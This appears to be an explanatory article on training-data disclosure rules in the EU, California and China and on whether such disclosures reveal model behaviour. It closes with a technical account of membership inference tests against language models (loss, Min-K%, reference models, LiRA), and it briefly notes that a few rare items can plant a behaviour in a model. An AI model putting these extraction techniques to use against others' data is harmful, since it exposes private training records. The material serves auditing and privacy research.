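# Training data provenance requirements and what they can verify about model behaviour

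## Training data and what a regulator wants to know from it

Training data provenance is the record of where an AI model's training data came from, who made it, and what the developer did to it before training. Keeping this record used to be voluntary, but laws in the European Union, California and China now make parts of it compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training datasets.

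These laws rest on the hope that outsiders can judge a model better if they know what it was trained on. But regulators often care about what a model does, such as whether it gives false answers, treats one group worse than another, or carries a defect that somebody planted. Inferring such behaviour from a written record takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them makes the conclusion unreliable.

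### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that continues text by predicting the next token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. Its behaviour comes largely from its weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. The weights start out random. During training, the model predicts each next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain no index of the training documents and nothing to show which documents changed which weights, so a regulator has to ask for a record of the training data.

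Few developers publish the whole procedure. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of making the model family of that name, and the institute released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the models.

Before training, the team filtered 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which together held 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length and pages not in English, leaving 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies, near copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion, under 4 per cent of the original. A classifier then sorted these pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, where "quality" meant similarity to a few collections of chat transcripts, instructions and plain-language explanations. For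 a separate collection of academic PDFs, the team used Google's Gemma 3 models to check for personal information and removed 4.9 per cent of the documents based on their output.

The team then mixed the data, training on 5.93 trillion tokens drawn in different proportions from a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens of web pages, PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopaedias. To choose the proportions, they trained many very small models on different blends, scored them on a set of tests, and fitted a statistical model to predict the scores of untried blends. The resulting mix gives extra weight to science and software. Code makes up 137 billion tokens of the pool and 409 billion of the mix, so the average piece of code appears about three times. For web pages, the team discarded low-quality text and repeated the best text up to seven times. Two developers could therefore start from the same pool, publish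 the same list of sources, and train on very different data.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses this mix. Many developers call the next stage mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for tests of whether a text was in a model's training data, describes it as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve skills such as mathematics. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, and a little over 57 billion of those were synthetic data, meaning text that another model or program wrote. One synthetic source, CraneMath, began as mathematical web pages that another group had filtered into a dataset. Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3, a Chinese model, rewrite that dataset with a prompt from a third group's project. They did this because the third group's own version, written with Meta's Llama models, came with licence restrictions. It is not obvious what a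 developer should enter for CraneMath on a form with one box for "source".

Post-training comes last and shapes how the model responds to people. The Olmo team fine-tuned on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks. Much of the text used to update the weights in that last step is the model's own output, which did not exist when the dataset was compiled. The team made two versions from one base model, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly, so both have the same pretraining record.

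Commercial developers disclose much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers data and training in about two paragraphs. It describes a proprietary mix of public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, and names deduplication and classification as the cleaning methods, but gives no quantities.

### Three claims behind one conclusion

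Suppose a regulator reads a provenance record and concludes that the model is safe in some respect. The conclusion depends on three claims that are easy to run together:

1. The record is true and complete.
2. This data produced these weights.
3. Data like this leads to behaviour like that.

A regulator wants to know whether a developer's record of its training data is accurate, whether that data produced the released model, and how the model will behave. Evidence on one of these questions does little to answer the others. A developer could prove that a dataset produced a model and still lie about having licensed the dataset. Another could keep an accurate record of its training data but release weights from a different training run. An auditor could be certain of both the record and the run and still have no idea what the model will do.

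Checking that a disclosure is complete is harder than checking that it is true. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish whether a developer used the data it disclosed from whether it used anything else. The second is very difficult to check because the auditor does not know what to look for, and the developer may not know either. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis of the state's bill, cites a 2023 finding by Schaul and colleagues that many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted material in it.

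Even with Olmo 3, outsiders must take it partly on trust that the released data produced the weights. Ettinger and colleagues note that the training mixes they released are reconstructions of the data sampled during the actual runs. To confirm the link by retraining, an outsider would have to repeat about 47 days of base-model training, most of it on 1,024 high-end processors, for the larger model alone.

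There is some evidence that training data can be used to predict a model's behaviour. Olmo's mixing method makes such predictions, and they held on average. When the team trained larger test models on the recommended blend of web topics, mean performance improved, though scores fell slightly on 13 of 54 tasks. But average benchmark scores are very different from the behaviour that worries a regulator, and Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. A developer can get fair behaviour from skewed data by giving more weight to examples from minority groups or by changing the training algorithm. Behaviour also depends on the software around the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, yet Anthropic has Fable block some biology requests that Mythos will accept from vetted users.

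The following sections cover each claim in turn. Much of the evidence comes from tests that sort cases into two groups, such as texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. Three measures recur. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that a test wrongly flags as positive. The base rate is the share of positives among the cases tested. AUROC is the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

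The base rate causes the most trouble in practice. If a developer trained on 100 books out of 10,000, a test that detects all 100 with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent will also flag 495 books the developer didn't train on. About five in six of the flagged books are then false positives, even though the test's AUROC is at least 0.95.

### How much an outsider gets to see

Researchers were calling for dataset documentation before laws required it. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, a standard document to accompany each dataset, and Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed a dataset nutrition label to warn of incomplete or biased data. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a project of Shayne Longpre and colleagues, published a large audit of the licensing and attribution of AI datasets. Shen and colleagues partly credit this kind of advocacy for today's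 mandates. While a datasheet describes a dataset for people who may want to use it, the laws attach the description to a model, which raises the question of whether the model was trained on the data described.

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into levels by what the outsider ends up holding. Olmo 3 gives an idea of each.

| Level | What the outsider receives | Example from Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
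| 1a. Dataset information | Statistics, kinds of source, processing steps, presence of personal, copyrighted or synthetic material | Web pages supply 76 per cent of pretraining tokens |
| 1b. Supply-chain information | Who collected, licensed, sold or labelled the data, and on what terms | A crawler named AI2Bot gathered the academic PDFs and did not bypass paywalls |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no to the question whether a given document is in the data | Whether a particular paper is among those PDFs |
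| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or the prompts that generated it | A sample mix of about 150 billion tokens |
| 2c. Full access | The entire dataset for one or more stages | All 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens |

Provenance, as used here, covers both levels 1a and 1b, since it includes processing as well as origin. The important difference is between level 1, where the outsider has only the developer's description, and level 2, where there is data to check, or at least an answer about a specific document. Much of the description at level 1 cannot be checked against the model. For example, questioning a chatbot will not reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. The levels are not ranked by usefulness. A novelist, for instance, would learn more from an honest yes or no about whether their novel was used than from a random sample of a billion tokens.

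That novelist's case illustrates what Shen and colleagues call the specification gap, the gap between a transparency law's aim and the disclosure needed to achieve it. She wants to know whether a developer trained on her book so that she can assert her copyright. AB 2013 requires the developer to state whether its datasets include any copyrighted material. For a model trained on the open web, the answer is almost certain to be yes, whether or not the developer used her book. The EU summary may not help her much more. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its crawlers may be exposed to "most forms of publicly available online data". She needs a membership query, but Shen and colleagues found no current policy that mandates one.

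The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) recommends that developers tell rights-holders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a particular domain. This is voluntary, and developers would not have to disclose whether they used a particular work.

The gap is even wider for anyone interested in model behaviour. Shen and colleagues list fourteen aims of data transparency and the disclosure each requires, but predicting what a model will do is not among them. The closest is a person's wish to know whether a model's predictions can be trusted for someone with their profile. Even full access to the data would not be enough to predict behaviour, which also depends on choices inside the training algorithm that no level of access covers.

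In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026) objects to solving this with finer detail, because knowing what a dataset contains gives little insight into why it is there. For example, a reader with a complete list of the pages that survived Olmo's quality filter could not tell from it that they were chosen partly for their likeness to chat transcripts. But Orr's concern is accountability for such decisions, and an auditor who wants to forecast model behaviour might not need the reasons if the data itself were available.

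### What the laws are for

Legislators were mostly thinking about legal rights rather than prediction. According to Recital 107 in the AI Act's preamble, the public summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest to use and defend the rights that EU law gives them. To protect trade secrets, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

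The European Commission adds other beneficiaries, including people whose personal data went into training, companies that build on a model and want to assess the diversity of its data, and customers worried about lock-in. The summary also bears on behaviour, since researchers may use it to evaluate a model's limitations and the risks from its data. Developers must also describe how they removed illegal content, because a model might reproduce it at scale, which is one of the simplest ways that training data affects behaviour.

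In California, the bill's author, Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin, said consumers could use the documentation to decide whether they trust a system, compare it with its rivals, or guard against its shortcomings. Others expected more from the documentation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that transparency about training data helps to address biases, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and other problematic outputs. The California Labor Federation wanted the public to be able to understand how well software that screens job applicants might work.

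*AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, makes the strongest claim, that the usefulness and fairness of what an AI produces depend "entirely" on its training data. "Entirely" cannot be right, because two products with the same weights but different safeguards can produce different outputs. Data surely matters a great deal, but a legislator cannot work out from that which details to ask for. In April 2024 the bill called for a description of each dataset, but by June it called for only a high-level summary.

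None of the transparency instruments that *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reviews requires a developer to disclose the weights or any measure of how much a particular work influenced the model's outputs, an omission that matters especially for questions about behaviour.

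## What the disclosure laws require and what developers have published

The EU requires developers to fill in and publish a standard form about their training data. California requires them to post a page covering twelve topics in their own words. China requires a check of a random sample of the training data itself. The EU form is the most detailed of the public documents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply.

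### The EU form

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model, including those who release their models under open-source licences, to publish a summary of its training data by the time the model reaches the EU market. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The template covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but excludes text that a model looks up while answering. Some of its fields would be much more useful than others for predicting a model's behaviour.

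Size is one of the least helpful disclosures. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. For images the boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion images, and for audio and video they are 10,000 and 1 million hours. The middle text box spans a factor of 10,000, so it covers both Olmo 3, with 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, and a model trained on a thousandth as much. The top box is also uninformative, because nearly everyone ticks it. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found that Google had ticked it for Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI for GPT-5.5, and Hugging Face for SmolLM3, a small open model.

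The other general entries are more useful. Developers give the latest date on which they collected data, so an auditor can predict that the model will lack information about later events unless other software supplies it. They describe the languages covered, which gives some indication of where the model will be weak. They also list the kinds of content, such as source code or press articles. Regional or demographic characteristics would help anyone worried about bias, but developers need to report them only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide.

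Developers must name and link to every "large" public dataset they used in training. A dataset is public if a third party compiled it and offers it free for download, and large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type used in training. A developer that used only part of a dataset must describe its general approach to choosing that part. The list of public datasets may be the most useful field on the form, since anybody can download a named dataset and read it.

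The 3 per cent threshold weakens this requirement, though. A developer that used as much public text as Olmo 3 did in pretraining could leave any dataset under about 178 billion tokens unnamed. Olmo 3's entire mid-training mix was 100 billion tokens, and post-training datasets are usually much smaller. So the rule tends to leave data used in the later stages of training unnamed. Developers must still describe the smaller datasets in general terms, but a sentence or two might be enough.

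A developer states whether it has licensed data from rights-holders and ticks the types of data involved. A model trained on one newspaper's archive could therefore have the same entries here as one trained on ten thousand medical textbooks. The Commission reasons that rights-holders already know about the contracts because they are parties to them, but an auditor is not a party. For private datasets from other sellers, the developer must name only those the public already knows of and describe the rest in general terms.

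A developer that crawled web pages itself must name its crawlers, describe how they treat paywalls and opt-outs, and give the dates of collection. It must also list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content scraped. Small companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. With a full list, an auditor could look for propaganda sites or medical forums, sample the pages, and form some idea of what the model had learned. But developers have to list domains only for their own crawling. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, which they need only name and link to. Olmo 3's web pages all came from Common Crawl, so a developer that built its model the same way would list domains only for the PDFs that its own crawler gathered.

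In the fields for user data, developers state whether they trained on people's conversations with the model and whether they trained on data from their other services and, if so, which ones. Maynard found that OpenAI and Meta declared user data, while the teams behind three open models declared none. A "yes" gives an auditor reason to test whether the model repeats what users typed, but the developer doesn't have to say how much user data it used or how it used it.

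Developers that trained on synthetic data must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it. The Olmo team, for example, would name Qwen3 for CraneMath, a set of mathematical pages it had Qwen3 rewrite. The name is useful because a model trained on another's output can pick up that model's habits and errors. A developer that used its own unreleased model must give some information about that model, but needs to describe its training data only in general terms, and only where rights-holders or others need the description.

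This form does not suit reinforcement learning well. The Commission counts feedback from another AI model as synthetic data and puts human feedback under "other sources", but there is no obvious place for text that a model writes and is then trained on. Developers also do not have to describe what they rewarded, which may affect behaviour as much as anything they must describe.

The last part of the form covers processing, where an auditor interested in behaviour would most want detail. Developers describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and how they remove illegal content that the model might otherwise reproduce, such as child sexual abuse material. But the Commission explicitly leaves out choices made to increase a model's capability, so the Olmo team's quality classifier would not appear. Developers can also withhold the exact mix of sources, because the Commission wanted to protect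 "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

A disclosure form completed honestly and in full would let readers make a few modest predictions, mostly about information the model will lack or tasks it can't do, but would rarely let them predict how the model will behave toward a user.

### What developers have filed

The largest developers published nothing that researchers could find for months after the obligation began in August 2025. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported no meaningful summaries from OpenAI, Google or Mistral, although all three had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

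They did find four summaries from smaller developers, and a fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, that resembled the template but did not claim to be a summary. They broke the template into 242 measures, such as whether the developer gave a contact address or whether a description was clear. One evaluator marked each measure as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and the other checked the marks. They weighted the measures by importance and averaged them into two scores, one for transparency and one for usefulness to people exercising their rights.

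Transparency scores ranged from 33.3 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 92.9 per cent for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative. The three other documents scored between 82.5 and 88 per cent. When asked about its use of public data, Microsoft answered that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) pointed out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams can complete the form without much trouble, wealthy companies can too.

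The evaluators scored "correctness" as one of six qualities, but they had no access to the training data behind the summaries, so the grades don't show whether the summaries are true. Bria AI, which makes image models, stated that it had trained only on licensed data. Most of the form then didn't apply, and Bria scored 100 per cent for transparency about scraped data. It would have received the same score if its statement were false. The evaluators also treated optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who go beyond the minimum, so a low score doesn't by itself prove a breach of the law.

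The large developers have since filed. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July, four days before enforcement began. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. The lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work. Its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab believes need one but lack it. In August the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, but the tally now also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

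The following transparency scores, out of 100, come from AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, with Apertus for comparison.

| Model | Overall | Public datasets | Scraped data | User data | Synthetic and other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 67 | 50 | 73 | 74 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60 | 6 | 61 | 45 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 57 | 36 | 68 | 45 | 51 |
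| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 57 | 7 | 62 | 100 | 62 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 54 | 47 | 40 | 72 | 26 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 53 | 32 | 55 | 86 | 15 |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The low scores for public datasets matter most for predicting behaviour, because those are the data an outsider could have inspected. Most developers say they used Common Crawl, but the AI Accountability Lab found that they don't say which snapshots. Each snapshot holds different pages, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which pages were used. The lab notes on its *Claude Opus 5* page that Anthropic describes no other individual dataset.

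The Commission wants developers to list the domains they scraped, with entries like "example.com". As of August, AI Accountability Lab had found no developer that named the specific websites it crawled. Anthropic wrote that its crawled data for Claude Opus 5 includes technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites and mathematics sites, under top-level domains such as .com and .org. Almost any large crawl of the web would fit that description, so an auditor can't use it to distinguish Anthropic's data from a competitor's, let alone to predict a difference between their models.

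Other entries don't make clear whether the developer took any action. The lab quotes Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which would be true whether or not it used them. The lab also found that xAI's summary for Grok does not mention removing child sexual abuse material, so readers can't tell from the summary whether xAI removed any.

It can be unclear which model a summary describes. Google issued one document for a whole family of models despite differences in how it trained them, whereas Anthropic and Mistral published separate documents for models in the same family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission lets developers share a summary between versions only if the contents would be identical. When a developer trains a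 released model further on data that changes the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. But OpenAI's summary, dated September, can hardly describe data that the company has yet to collect, and a version released between updates could behave differently because of that data.

These gaps seem to extend beyond the EU form. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a longer-running survey that scores companies on a wide range of disclosures about their main models, found that training data was among the topics on which they were most opaque. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, yet AI Accountability Lab lists four of IBM's Granite models among those whose EU summaries it could not find. The number of summaries is therefore a poor measure of how much the public knows, because a company can disclose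 a great deal without filing one or file one that discloses very little.

### What the Commission can see in private

Developers must disclose much more to the Commission than to the public. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that they must keep up to date and provide on request. This documentation covers the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and its methods for detecting unsuitable sources and biases. It also describes the training process, including the key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless their models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

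An official with this file could predict the model's behaviour better than a reader of the public form could. Learning that the developer had tripled the weight of code in the training data, or had rewarded answers that users rated highly, would give the official specific things to test. However, the file consists of the developer's own statements, and Annex XI does not require the developer to attach any of the data.

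Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission might argue that this includes a sample of the training data, but the Article doesn't say so. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 92 is the more direct way to find out what a model does, because officials can observe the model's behaviour instead of inferring it from a description of the data.

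The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101, a developer risks the same fine for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine deters lying only if someone might discover the lie, and the Commission says that its AI Office will check whether developers have filled in the form correctly, but not whether they trained on any specific work. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 don't need a summary until 2 August 2027, and their developers may leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

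The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the office. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions. The questions concerned cybersecurity, the access that outside evaluators get, and how developers monitor their models after release.

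The office separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the office had contacted developers who had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. So the first enforcement over training data has concerned missing paperwork and copyright, while the safety questions concerned the models' security and testing. Euractiv does not report any demand for the training data itself.

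Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to regulating behaviour through data. It applies to "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Their developers must record where the data came from and how they prepared it, examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The public summary sets no comparable standard, so a developer could train on very unrepresentative data and still fill in the summary correctly.

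These duties do not apply yet. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Even then, when a developer builds a high-risk system without training a model, Article 10's rules on data quality cover only the testing data. A company that sorts CVs with someone else's unmodified model might therefore never have to account for what that model learned in pretraining.

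### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems made available to Californians since the start of 2022, and developers must update their documentation when they substantially modify a system. The law requires a high-level summary of the datasets, covering:

1. their sources or owners
2. how they further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
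4. the types of data points, including any labels
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
9. any cleaning or other modification, and its purpose
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used them
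12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The second and ninth of these topics go further than the EU form because they cover purposes as well as facts. A frank answer to the ninth would also cover quality filtering, which the Commission's form leaves out. In other respects, California requires less. Its law sets no threshold above which a developer must name a dataset and does not require a list of domains. It also prescribes no layout, so readers will struggle to compare one developer's page with another's.

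The law also sets no penalty of its own and names no agency to enforce it. A case would probably have to rely on California's general unfair competition law. Shen and colleagues include this kind of weakness in what they call the enforcement gap, meaning that a rule has little effect if nobody checks compliance or can punish violations. They compare this to nutrition labels on food, which also have enforcement problems.

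The early filings give little detail. According to Orr, OpenAI lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. These categories cover nearly every kind of data a language model could be trained on, so an auditor reading the entry might not notice if OpenAI changed half its training mix.

In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that a chatbot appears to have written Anthropic's entire filing, citing stylistic habits such as bulleted lists with bold labels. This is weak evidence about whether the contents are accurate, because people and chatbots can both write accurate or false filings. It does raise the question of whether anyone at Anthropic checked the text against the company's records, and the law doesn't require anyone to show that this was done. xAI has sued to overturn the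 law.

### China's sampling rules

In February 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued the technical document TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It limits the amount of bad content in training data and requires that it be measured. Developers assess their own services or hire an outside firm to do so, and regulators use the results when deciding whether to register a service.

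Before collecting data from a source, a developer must assess it and reject it if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer checks again after collecting the data. For the overall assessment, people read a random sample of at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and at least 96 per cent must pass. Software also screens a random sample of at least 10 per cent of the data using keywords and classifiers, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must pass. An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. These include threats to state power and "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and violations of privacy.

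A random sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate an overall proportion, however large the whole collection is. If 4 per cent of the data is bad, the sample will usually come within about 0.6 percentage points of the true figure. The pass mark is a more serious limitation than the sample size, because it allows a lot of bad data in a large collection. The Olmo team had 9.7 billion web pages left after removing duplicates, and 4 per cent of that is 388 million. The test also cannot rule out rare items, and a small number of those can be enough to plant a behaviour.

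The assessment is still a much better check on whether the record is true than the EU form or the California page, because somebody has compared a claim about the data with the data itself. But it goes to the regulator rather than the public, and outsiders must trust whoever drew the sample. A developer could also pass with one dataset and train on another, because nothing in the sampling connects the data to the finished model.

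The same TC260 document also requires developers to test the model's outputs, a step that would be redundant if inspecting the data were enough to predict them. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must pass. Separate question sets check that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

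China has since put the approach into national standards, which took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654-2025 succeeds TC260-003, GB/T 45652-2025 covers the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data, and GB/T 45674-2025 covers data labelling. The "T" means the standards are recommended, so they have force because regulators use them when approving services.

### Contents and decisions

All three systems concentrate on what is in the data, so they are open to Orr's objection that a list of contents does not explain why anything is there. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how those crawlers find new pages or which pages they fetch first. Research on web crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards makes a series of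 improvised choices look orderly and inevitable.

For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford interviewed dataset creators, who described scarce resources, reliance on shortcuts for compiling data and judging its quality, and uncertainty over who should be responsible for the result. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers making safety claims decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that a regulator with access only to technical findings will miss those decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would require developers to disclose their choices but not to make any particular ones.

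For someone who wants to predict behaviour, Orr's argument is clearly right on one point, that a list of what went in does not show what the developer left out. The omissions can matter as much as the contents. Someone reading only the web pages that passed the Olmo team's filters would find it hard to tell whether a dialect is rare because few people write in it or because a filter misclassified it as spam. The difference matters to an auditor because in the second case the filter has probably removed other dialects too.

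But this auditor needs the filter itself, and the developer's reasons for choosing it would add little. With the code and the original snapshots, she could run the filter on different dialects and measure what it removes. The filter would produce the same data, and so the same model, whether the developer chose it after careful study or because it was the first one available.

A developer's reasons for its data choices become useful when an auditor has no access to the data, as is usual. She learns more from a statement that the developer filtered for similarity to chat transcripts than from "we applied quality filters." The laws cover such reasons more than Orr and Martino Lena suggest. California requires developers to disclose the purpose of any data cleaning, and Annex XI requires them to explain their design choices, although only the authorities see these explanations. Article 10 will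 also cover the assumptions behind the data used in high-risk systems.

Developers' reasons are even harder to check than the contents of their data, which is the problem with asking for more of them. An inspector who doubts a statement about copyright or language can, at least in principle, check it against the data, but she can't check why an engineer chose one filter over another two years earlier. If developers already tidy up their accounts of what they did, they are likely to do the same with their reasons. Requiring them to publish the filtering code, the crawler's rules for choosing pages and the proportions of the final mix would capture many of the decisions Orr cares about in a form that someone could test.

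## Testing a disclosure by questioning the model

An auditor who doubts a disclosure but can't see the training data may still have access to the finished model. The disclosure could list data that the developer did not use (a false inclusion) or leave out data that it did use (an omission). To find either error, the auditor has to work out from the model's output whether a particular text was in its training data.

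The usual method is membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried it on classifiers trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One dataset held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive. Researchers therefore call these tests "attacks", but an auditor can also use them to check a developer's claims.

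### How membership inference works

Training makes a model's training texts more probable, so a text that the model predicts unusually well may be one of them. The auditor feeds the text to the model, records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token t of x, given the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text x, and a lower loss means the model predicts the text better. She can compute the loss herself if the weights are public. Otherwise she needs a programming interface that returns token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not show.

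A low loss proves little on its own, because some text, such as a standard software licence, is easy for any decent model to predict. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes several corrections. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program. Another, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. A third subtracts the loss under a reference model, ideally one trained on similar data without the text in question. If the audited model predicts the text much better than the reference model does, training on that text is a plausible explanation.

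The auditor then scores texts that she knows were outside the training data and sets a threshold that only 1 per cent of them pass. This gives her a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, provided that these texts resemble the suspect text in everything except membership in the training data. The true-positive rate is the share of real training texts that pass the same threshold.

The strongest tests compare two possible worlds:

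Λ(x) = p(observed loss, if the developer trained with x) / p(observed loss, if the developer trained without x)

If Λ is 20, the loss she observed is twenty times as probable if the developer used the text as if it didn't. A result by Neyman and Pearson implies that no other test based on the same loss can identify more training texts at the same false-positive rate, as long as both probabilities are right. To estimate them, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, trains many reference models on random halves of a large pool of texts. About half of the models are trained on any given text, and the two groups' losses give the two probabilities. An auditor of a commercial model can't do this because she has neither the developer's data nor the money to train dozens of copies.

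### How well it works on language models

Some early membership tests looked impressive but may have been detecting the age of the texts. A popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after the start of 2023 as the comparison group. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a simple classifier, which counted words and never used the language model, caught 94.7 per cent of the training texts at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, far better than any membership test on that benchmark.

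Duan and colleagues got much worse results with closer comparison groups when they ran five tests on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. AUROC stayed below 0.6 on every kind of text except GitHub code. They attribute this to the size of the training dataset, which the models saw only about once, and to the overlap between texts inside and outside it. In the average Wikipedia article outside the training data, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

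Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by relying on the fact that developers shuffle their data before training. The texts a model was trained on just before a given point therefore come from the same distribution as those not yet used. With this split, six published tests on Pythia models were equivalent to guessing. They scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and most identified about 1 per cent of training texts at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

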